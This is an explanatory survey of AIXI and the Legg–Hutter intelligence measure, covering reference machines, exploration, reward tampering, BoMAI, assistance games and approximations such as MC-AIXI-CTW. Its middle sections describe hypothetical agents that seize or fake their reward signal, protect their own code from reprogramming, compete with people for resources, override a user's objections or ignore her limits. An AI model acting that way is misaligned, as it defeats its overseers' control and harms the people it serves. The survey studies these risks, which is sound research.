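A pure predictor recovers from a bad machine because it receives the right answer whatever it predicted. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of a bad machine. If we record a million coin tosses as a string of bits, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for the string and gives it a probability of about 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. We can alter the machine so that the program 0 prints the whole string, and any program beginning with 1 does what the original machine would do with the remaining bits. The altered machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

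A predictor that uses the altered machine at first favors the million-bit string. After the first bit that doesn't match, its predictions are the same as on the ordinary machine. Young (2026) gives the general bound in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. The extra loss, in bits, is less than the length of the prefix that makes one machine imitate the other. In Müller's example the prefix is a single 1, so the total extra loss is less than one bit, however long the sequence. Worse machines can make the loss arbitrarily large, but it is always finite. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and giving the predictor plenty of background knowledge first largely removes the problem.

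For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, Leike and Hutter's bound on the prefix length is four bits. Moving to this machine would therefore add about four bits to a predictor's total loss, but AIXI on the same machine can lose half its reward in every round, forever.

### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter describe both of their machines as unnatural, but it is hard to define the word so that it applies to both. One could require that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short prefix. This rules out the indifference machine for long lifetimes, because that machine needs *m* extra bits to run an ordinary program. The dogmatic machine needs only four. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the prefix has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. The requirement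 therefore still allows a machine that makes AIXI idle. Applying it also means choosing an ordinary machine for comparison, so, as Leike and Hutter say, it only moves the choice elsewhere.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine at the start. He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. In his example, the ordinary machine needs the million-bit string to imitate the altered one, but the altered one needs only a single bit to imitate the ordinary one. He defined a random walk among universal machines. Fixing a machine's first input bit turns it into another machine, which reads the rest of the input. At each step, the walk picks the bit at random, unless only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, these shares would be natural weights, and unnatural machines would have very small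 ones.

The walk never settles into stable shares. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the series may never come back. He compares this to a computer virus, since each machine mostly runs slightly modified copies of itself. He also argues that any other attempt to find a natural machine will leave some ambiguity, because the strings that a machine prints are names for things, and systematically swapping the names produces machines with just as good a claim to be natural. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but somebody has to choose the set.

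Recent work hasn't removed the choice of reference machine either. Young averages over all universal machines instead of picking one, and proves that the average is always equivalent to the prior of some single universal machine. The weights of the average are still an arbitrary choice. Data can correct them, and Young shows that the average excess error per sequence falls to zero as the dataset grows. This is again a result about prediction, where the data don't depend on what the predictor does.

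*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine as a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in other languages and run them through interpreters. This agreement would make Legg–Hutter scores comparable, but it wouldn't show that AIXI acts sensibly with the agreed machine.

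*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts only predictions that hold on every universal machine. If the Legg–Hutter score had to meet this standard, it could not rank any two policies that act differently. Where their actions differ, an environment like those in Leike and Hutter's Pareto proof can favour either policy. A machine can put nearly all its weight on such an environment, so each policy outscores the other on some machine. Some theorems do hold on every machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that its reference machine is arbitrary, then proves that on any machine the universal prior includes worlds where agent and environment are arbitrarily similar. But such a theorem doesn't determine which actions AIXI will take.

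There is a reasonable argument that ordinary machines are not dogmatic. On an ordinary machine, a program for the punishing environment must contain everything needed for the normal mixture, plus the policy and the rule for punishment. If these additions took 30 bits, the odds would be about a billion to one against punishment, instead of ten to one in favour, and the threat would hardly affect AIXI. A plain programming language would therefore plausibly be good enough, but the argument is not a proof, because it covers only one kind of bad environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* also uses a very simple machine for its first tests, but suggests that a complex one should resemble the real world.

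### Adding exploration

Even a well-chosen reference machine does not guarantee that AIXI learns what it needs to know. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted the conjecture that AIXI always ends up acting optimally, and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior ends up acting optimally in every computable environment, even when its performance is averaged over time.

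*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a prior that looks reasonable. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown cycle and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never giving a reward and a quarter to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining quarter over all later cycles. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trying the unknown action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the action at cycle 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again. If the action begins to give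 rewards at cycle 1,000, the agent will get only half of the available reward from then on.

Because the problem is too little exploration, researchers have built agents that explore more than AIXI. BayesExp explores for a while whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Its performance, averaged over time, approaches the optimum on any reference machine. Optimistic agents, which act on favourable hypotheses until evidence refutes them, have a similar guarantee in a restricted set of environments.

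*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore et al., 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, roughly one draw in eleven would be an ordinary environment. After such a draw, the agent would usually deviate from π and discover that no punishment follows. The paper proves that the agent's expected shortfall from optimal performance goes to zero in every environment in the class.

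Extra exploration can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines with many arms, where the first arm always pays 1 − ε, one unknown arm pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With 100 candidates for the unknown arm, 100 rounds and ε = 0.01, a Bayesian agent that isn't too patient always pulls the first arm and loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best arm. The sampling agent tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

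*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. For bounded planning horizons, its performance converges to the optimum with certainty, not just on average. Leike and Hutter had listed this as impossible, relying on a proof that covered only agents that don't randomise.

All these guarantees compare an agent with the best it could do from its current position, not with the best it could have done from the beginning. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that an agent stuck in an inescapable trap with very low reward therefore counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better there. Leike and colleagues add that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore every trap, in case it contains high reward.

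Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose an agent is certain to converge to optimal performance in every computable environment, and no course of action in its real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event will either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. Roughly, this is because there is always some computable environment that has looked exactly like the real one so far, but where one more try at something would unlock maximal reward forever. The agent has to perform well in that environment too, so it can never stop trying things. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

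The theorem also covers the destruction of things people value, so an agent with this guarantee will eventually cause any harm that remains within its reach. This is a serious defect in a helper. AIXI may do too little because it expects a punishment that would never come, but its caution can also be right. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too great.

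They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that, for bounded planning horizons, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. Because the mentor chooses the exploratory actions, Mentee could discover that a dogmatic threat is empty without having to try everything itself. This guarantee is weaker than optimality but more relevant to usefulness, because it compares the agent with someone who already does the work. It doesn't limit how long Mentee may take to catch up, and it offers no protection against a mentor who takes dangerous actions.

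## An agent that achieves goals other than ours

An agent with a good prior and enough exploration can learn to collect reward in a great many environments. Its Legg–Hutter score doesn't depend on whether anybody wants the things that earn the reward, because the score is an average over what Genewein and colleagues call "all computable reward functions".

In an invented example, an agent filters mail. In each cycle a message arrives, clearly marked as genuine or junk, and the agent delivers or deletes it. In the first environment, the agent earns 2<sup>−k</sup> in cycle *k* for delivering genuine mail or deleting junk. In the second, the same messages arrive, but the agent earns its reward for doing the opposite. A good learner starts by delivering genuine mail, because the first environment is slightly simpler. If that earns nothing, it reverses its behaviour from the second cycle on. Its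 value is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, where it misses the first cycle's reward, which is half the total. A fixed filter that always delivers genuine mail and deletes junk has a value of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second.

The learner outscores the filter no matter how little weight the second environment has. This advantage doesn't help someone who wants to read her letters and avoid scams. If somebody reverses the reward, the learner, unlike the filter, will delete her letters and deliver the scams. If she controls the reward, though, she can teach the learner what she considers junk and change that next year. The score measures how well an agent takes on whatever goal the reward expresses, so the agent's usefulness to her depends on whether that goal is hers.

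In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve ours. The Legg–Hutter score measures the first property, with reward as the objective. Russell thinks AI researchers were wrong to aim for intelligence in this sense, because people can't write down their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did write down.

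### When people supply the reward

Hutter's plan to have people supply the reward is like training a dog with treats, which works as long as the dog can't get the treats by itself. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The entry's title comes from a later version of the argument.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), place a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world that can change what the agent perceives. Every action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world. The agent receives its reward through the box, like any other observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle.

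Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than *P*. Leaving it alone is worth less than *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. This bound is cautious because it allows for the possibility that, if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing while honest work earns the maximum. If a failed attempt did not reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero would be enough.

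Other built-in goals can fail in the same way. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result programs the box to show that result. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Ring and Orseau found that only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from signals it programmed. But such an agent studies whatever it doesn't yet understand, which is rarely what people need it to do.

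Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box, which an agent with a dogmatic prior might never do. If the agent does believe in it, the Legg–Hutter score does not penalise the agent's behaviour. A world with a delusion box can be a computable environment like any other, and an agent that gives itself the most reward the environment allows has done as well there as any agent could. Under the definition, the goal system is part of the environment, so the agent can interfere with it.

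Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box could still do harm if the environment can change its code. In their simplified case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that repeats one action and makes the box report zero reward. With full knowledge of its environment, a reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box already provides the maximum reward and all that remains is to prevent the replacement. The agent can change the reward and let all other information through, so it can still see any sign that its owner is about to reprogram it.

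### Whether an advanced agent would tamper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent could arrive at the same behaviour through ordinary learning. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter illustrate this with an imaginary magic box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways: they match the number on the box, or the number the camera sees. The designers intended the first, but both explanations predict the same rewards as long as the camera points at the box.

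The agent can test the two explanations by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent gives the camera explanation only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. If it is true, the card adds 0.4 to the reward in every cycle. Over 10,000 cycles, the expected gain is 0.001 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 4. The agent loses at most one cycle's reward, 0.6, by running the test. The test will succeed, because the reward does come from the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation can refute the hypothesis that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself.

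Their argument rests on six assumptions. An advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It rationally weighs the benefits of learning against the drawbacks. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the signal. It loses little by testing that hypothesis. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that can be won.

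The last two assumptions make the conclusion catastrophic. An agent that controls its reward can always use more energy to make that control a little more secure, and people need energy too, for instance to grow food. If the agent wins that competition, people don't survive. Much less has to go wrong for the agent to fail to be useful. If it holds a card in front of the camera and never fights anybody, its owner still doesn't get her work done.

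The most common objection is that a trained agent need not have reward as its goal. Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward during training reinforces whatever computations led to it, which may leave the agent with a different goal. Similarly, a person can refuse a drug she knows would feel wonderful because it would change what she cares about. Defenders of the argument reply with the example of a player that gets 50 tries at a different unfamiliar video game each day. They argue that the player can do well only by treating the score as evidence of what counts as success and then pursuing that, so an agent that does well at everything must be able to pursue reward deliberately.

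The reply shows that such an agent can pursue reward, but not that it will do so in every situation. Turner's objection is therefore serious for trained systems, whose goals nobody has written down. It doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises expected reward by definition.

Whether the third assumption, about bias, holds depends on what the agent has experienced. To an agent that has seen only chess positions, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that records the result. An AIXI that has only played chess might therefore never consider tampering. An agent that runs errands, however, needs a model of the world anyway, and adding the camera to that model takes few extra bits.

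The assumption that an agent loses little by running tests fails if the agent cares only about the near future. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent around this idea. They say that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks, because it would eventually take control of its own reward. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It plans only to the end of the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. By the time BoMAI could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it cares about, so it has nothing to gain from power there.

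BoMAI provably earns, eventually, at least as much reward as a human mentor would. A second proof shows that it probably becomes indifferent to outside power, if models of the world that include outside ambitions need more memory than an accurate model without them. BoMAI is as impractical to run as other agents of this kind. It also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and these will be correct only if the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The operator can ask for objections to an answer in the next episode, and would get better at judging answers over time.

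BoMAI's short horizon would lower its Legg–Hutter score, because it would never give up reward in the current episode to get more in later ones. A person who wants a safe adviser could reasonably prefer BoMAI to AIXI, even though AIXI scores higher.

### Replacing reward with a utility function

One way to keep an agent from seizing its reward signal is to give it a goal that doesn't depend on the signal, as Hibbard does in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. A person who could stimulate her brain's reward centre may decline because she cares about her health and the people around her and foresees that the habit would harm both. An agent could likewise judge its plans by the consequences its model of the world predicts. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard answers that an inaccurate one causes far simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a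 pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call a related principle current-RF optimization. The agent uses its current reward function to evaluate possible futures, including those in which it has altered that function. An agent that currently values sorted mail gains nothing by rewriting itself to value an empty inbox, because the mail would still be unsorted. This removes the motive to change the reward function, but not the motive to feed it false inputs, as with the card in front of the camera. Removing that motive too requires applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings.

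Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, carry the idea over to AIXI itself. One of their reasons is the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. They replace total reward with a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every possible history of actions and observations. The value of a policy π is its expected utility under the universal mixture ξ,

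$$V^{\pi}_{\xi,u} := \int u \, dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

where *P* gives the probabilities of the histories that π and ξ produce together. The new AIXI is the policy with the highest value. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which *u* adds up the rewards.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more cycle before pressing is always better, but never pressing the button is worth nothing. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring *u* to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can't make a large difference to a history's utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

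The utility function also has to cover histories that end. Some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions after a finite number of cycles, and one interpretation is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, a risky action is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction, and each cycle counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, while always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3, because there is no reward after the history ends. With a general utility function, a designer can choose the value of an ended history. In principle, the agent could then regard being switched off as no loss, which would remove one motive for resisting its owner. Wyeth and Hutter also explore another interpretation, in which the missing predictions represent ignorance and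 the agent assumes the worst. They describe their analysis as exploratory.

Their extension doesn't specify which utility function to use, and choosing one is hard for the same reason that choosing a reward is. The delusion box also remains a problem, because *u* still applies to what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the box even without a reward signal. Histories include actions, so *u* could penalise some ways of tampering, but only those the designer had anticipated.

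An AIXI agent whose utility function suits its owner will usually score below the Legg–Hutter maximum. If *u* requires genuine mail to be delivered, the agent will deliver it in both mail environments, even the one that rewards the opposite, so it will earn the same as the fixed filter. The agent may be just as good at prediction and planning as ordinary AIXI, but it scores lower because it pursues *u* rather than whatever each environment rewards.

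### Leaving the goal uncertain

Assistance games, the approach that Russell favours, don't require anyone to write the goal down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the formal version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function. It depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. She knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over it, *P*<sub>0</sub>. Both try to maximise the same quantity:

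$$\max_{\pi^{H},\,\pi^{R}} \; \mathbf{E}_{\theta \sim P_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here π<sup>H</sup> and π<sup>R</sup> are the policies of the person and the machine, *s* is the state of the world, the two *a*'s are their actions, and γ discounts later rewards. The machine doesn't receive the reward as a signal, so it gains nothing by setting such a signal to a high value. It has to use the person's actions to infer what she wants.

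Suppose a mail assistant is 80 per cent sure that its user wants a message deleted. Deleting it is worth 1 if she wants it gone and −10 if she wants to keep it, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Deleting it without asking has an expected value of 0.8 − 2, or −1.2. Asking first annoys her slightly, which counts as −0.1, but avoids the mistake, so its expected value is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. The assistant asks because it is uncertain what she wants and shares her interest in the outcome.

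Once the assistant is more than 99 per cent sure, it stops asking, because the expected loss from a mistake has dropped below 0.1. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if none of the values of θ that it considers matches what she really wants, the evidence will make it confident in whichever wrong value fits best, and it may then override her objections. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, is among the approaches that concern Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. The ambiguity about the camera can return here, because an assistant that learns from clicks has to decide whether "the user" is the woman at the desk or whatever produces the clicks.

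For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small worlds. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build in the video game Minecraft, where a person may have any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals. Their system extends AlphaZero, a program that plans by searching through possible moves, with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without such planning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

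That comes close to measuring usefulness directly, since it compares what people can do with and without the assistant. But it counts only the players' effort, not the cost of training and running the system. Minecraft goals are also easier to handle than most, because a finished building is a definite arrangement of blocks, whereas a person who asks for help with her career may not know what she wants until she has seen some options.

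### Cooperation with everyone else

An assistance game has one person, or at least a single goal. In a world with many people and machines, an agent can serve its own user well and still make everybody worse off. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) imagines three competing reservation systems in San Francisco in 2027. Each makes phantom bookings to secure tables for its users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does what its designers asked, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

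Trivedi and colleagues trace this failure to developers' assumptions that the world doesn't respond to the agent's policy, that it stays the same between training and use, and that other agents are just part of the environment to predict. They cite Legg and Hutter as an example of this approach. After release, however, people, institutions and other programs adapt, and the harder a system exploits old patterns, the sooner those patterns disappear. They call a very capable problem solver built on these assumptions a "solipsistic" superintelligence, and argue that it is unlikely to cooperate.

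Trivedi and colleagues argue that better models of how others will react won't solve this problem, because releasing a new system at large scale creates situations that no past data cover, people change their behaviour when they know a system is predicting it, and there are too many possible joint reactions to model. They add that even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough. People accept many decisions only because they had a chance to contest them, and a system that calculates the outcome in advance takes that chance away.

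Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reply that the set of all computable tasks includes changing environments and "all computable cooperative tasks". They conclude that maximising an approximate Legg–Hutter score doesn't, in principle, lead to solipsistic superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote that avoiding it is an important problem in practice, one that will require training and evaluation beyond today's large collections of mostly static tests. Joel Leibo is an author of both papers, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

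The reply is correct about the definition. A Legg–Hutter environment responds to the whole history of the agent's actions, so it can contain a restaurant that learns to overbook. But it can't contain people who react to an agent's published code before the agent has acted, because the environment depends on the agent's actions and not directly on its policy. It also can't contain other AIXI agents, because they aren't computable, though Genewein and colleagues point to a recent extension of the theory that includes them.

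The reply is weaker as reassurance. The computable tasks include games that reward cooperation and games that reward phantom bookings, and a high scorer does well in both. It can cooperate, but whether it does depends on the reward, as it did with the mail filter. Trivedi and colleagues are worried about what a system will do among other people's systems, which we can't predict from a high score alone.

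An agent can also fail a single user by ignoring the limits she sets. Suppose she asks it to free up space on her computer but leave her photographs alone, and it deletes them anyway because they take up the most room. The agent was working on the task she gave it, so this wouldn't show that it had goals of its own. But people also want an agent to respect their limits, and a test that only checks whether the task got done would give an agent that ignored them the same score as one that respected them.

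## AIXI's computing cost and a version that runs

No computer can run AIXI, whatever goal it is given. AIXI weighs every program that might be producing its observations, and some of those programs run forever without producing the next one. No general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow, because doing so would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of a probability in AIXI's mixture rises toward the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how far below that value the estimate still is.

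Some uncomputable quantities can be approximated. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) ask whether AIXI is "limit computable", meaning that a program could give a provisional answer at any time and would eventually settle on the right one, though nobody would know when it had. They argue that an ideal agent without this property would be useless as a guide to practical research. The original AIXI, with discounted rewards and an infinite horizon, lacks this property on at least some reference machines.

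One obstacle is that when two actions are equally good, their estimated values may keep overtaking each other forever, and no computation can establish that they are exactly equal. The other is that the original formula counts the reward in a possible future only if the interaction never ends, which no finite computation can confirm. Leike and Hutter remove both obstacles by accepting any action whose value is within a small ε of the best and by counting the reward received before an interaction ends. The resulting agent is limit computable but not computable. Hutter had already warned that this kind of convergence is extremely slow and has no direct practical use.

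Planning would take too much computation even if somebody supplied the probabilities. In the Two Coins Game, there are three guesses and three ways for the coins to land, so there are nine possible exchanges per cycle. Looking 20 cycles ahead means considering 9<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>19</sup>, sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 385 years to make one guess. This game has a shortcut because guesses don't affect the coins, but AIXI's formula has to work for games that have none.

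### AIXItl

Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. These programs are candidate agents, not environments. In every cycle, each one outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A program could win every time by exaggerating, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never claim more than their true expected reward under AIXI's mixture. It finds them before the first cycle by generating every string of length *l<sub>P</sub>* and checking whether it is such a proof. The computing times are

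$$t_{\text{setup}} = O(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}), \qquad t_{\text{cycle}} = O(2^{l}\cdot t)$$

Suppose *l* is 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text, and each program gets a millionth of a second per cycle. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> strings of that length, so a single action could take 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe. Ten more bits would multiply that time by 1,024. The setup would take even longer, because proofs are typically much longer than the programs they are about. Checking all proofs of 1,000 bits would take around 10<sup>307</sup> steps.

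In return, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof, where "good" refers to the reward that a program can justify claiming. Acting well therefore doesn't help a program that can't prove it. Switching between programs can also cause trouble, since one program may have to continue a plan that another started, like a chess player taking over somebody else's game. Hutter thinks AIXItl can be implemented directly only for toy environments at best. Someone who already had a good 100-bit program could run it by itself with a tiny fraction of the computation.

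### A version that learned to play small games

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary workstation. Like AIXI, it predicts with a mixture of hypotheses and plans by search, but it uses methods that need much less computation for both.

For prediction, it uses context-tree weighting. The agent's history is a string of bits, and each hypothesis is a tree that specifies which of the most recent bits matter for predicting the next one. One tree might look only at the last bit. Another might look at the last bit and, if that was a 0, also at the one before. For each context, the agent counts how often a 0 and a 1 have followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives the next bit a probability of

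$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being a 1. Three ones and no zeros, for example, give 0.875.

Larger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in the universal prior. If the maximum depth is three, the second tree above has a five-bit description and a weight of 2<sup>−5</sup>. There are 677 trees of depth four or less and 458,330 of depth five or less, and each further level roughly squares the number. Context-tree weighting still calculates the exact prediction of the whole mixture in time proportional to the depth. However, the mixture includes only environments that the agent can predict from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the experiments, rather than all computable environments.

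For planning, the agent samples possible futures instead of considering all of them. In each simulation it chooses an action, draws an observation and reward from its own predictions, and continues in this way for a few cycles. It keeps the average total reward that followed each action, and prefers actions with a high value of

$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

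The first term is the average reward after taking action *a* in history *h*, scaled by the number of cycles left, *m*, and the range of possible rewards, from α to β. The second is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. *T* counts the simulations, and *C* sets the size of the bonus. After 100 simulations, an action tried 4 times gets a bonus of 1.07*C*, and one tried 90 times gets 0.23*C*. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values an exact search would give under the agent's model.

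Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small games. In Tiger, for example, it has to choose between a door with gold behind it and a door with a tiger, and it can pay to listen first, which gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. In Extended Tiger, it can hear only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. The agent first trained with a lot of random exploration, and then played 5,000 cycles without any. For eight of the games, Veness and colleagues report the resources it needed for near-optimal play:

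| Game | Average reward per cycle | Training cycles | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

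The games score on different scales. In tic-tac-toe a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move. The agent's 0.60 is very good, but its opponent moved at random, and half a million moves is well over 100,000 games. Kuhn poker is a simplified game with three cards, and the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.06.

The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The best response is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper once. The scissors rounds break even on average, and one in three of them leads to a certain win with paper. One round in four is therefore a certain win, so the average score is 0.25 per round. The agent matches this score without being told about the opponent's pattern.

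Planning ahead made a large difference in Extended Tiger. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that chooses each action as if all later ones would be random, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In five of the other seven games, the two planners' average rewards differed by 0.01 or less.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

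Across the games, the agent did at least as well as two earlier general learning algorithms. But Veness and colleagues chose the context depth, the planning horizon and the amount of exploration separately for each game, which is more help than AIXI is supposed to need. AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward. This agent can't plan far enough ahead to do that, so it explores at random. Under its tic-tac-toe settings, it was still making about six moves in ten at random at the end of training. Veness and colleagues also say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The experiments show that AIXI can inspire a working program, but the program is general only within a small class of environments, and none of the games tested it on work that people needed done.

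### Whether computing cost should count

Hutter gives an example in which ignoring computation makes a hard problem look easy. Anyone who can find the two prime factors of a certain public number can read a message encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. A short program can find them by trying every candidate, but this would take far too long for a large number. Decryption is easy for AIXI because its choices take no time in the theory, and the program is so short that AIXI needs very little experience to learn it. A person with an encrypted message could write the same program but would lack the computing time to run it.

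Several researchers include resource limits in their definitions of intelligence. Ray Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and Pei Wang's definition requires an agent to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, it makes little sense to call AIXI the most intelligent agent, because nobody can run it and so it achieves no goals.

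Legg and Hutter answer that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them. If they are avoidable, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter do call getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they want to keep efficiency separate from intelligence.

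The second half of this answer is more convincing than the first. Real agents do face limits, but the Legg–Hutter score doesn't account for them, because the environment in the formula doesn't change until the agent acts, however long that takes. An agent that needs 10<sup>16</sup> years per move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves instantly, though it would be useless to a person.

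Dividing performance by computation is an obvious way to account for both, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed an efficiency-adjusted measure. But division can reverse a ranking in a way few users would accept. For example, an invented player of the same rock-paper-scissors game plays paper after the opponent has won with rock, and otherwise picks at random. The opponent wins with rock in one of every nine random rounds, so one round in ten is a certain win, and the player averages 0.10. If this player needs a millionth of a second per round, it scores 100,000 per second of computing. MC-AIXI-CTW averages 0.25 but needs 2.5 seconds per round, so it scores 0.1 per second, and the weaker player ranks ahead of it by a factor of a million.

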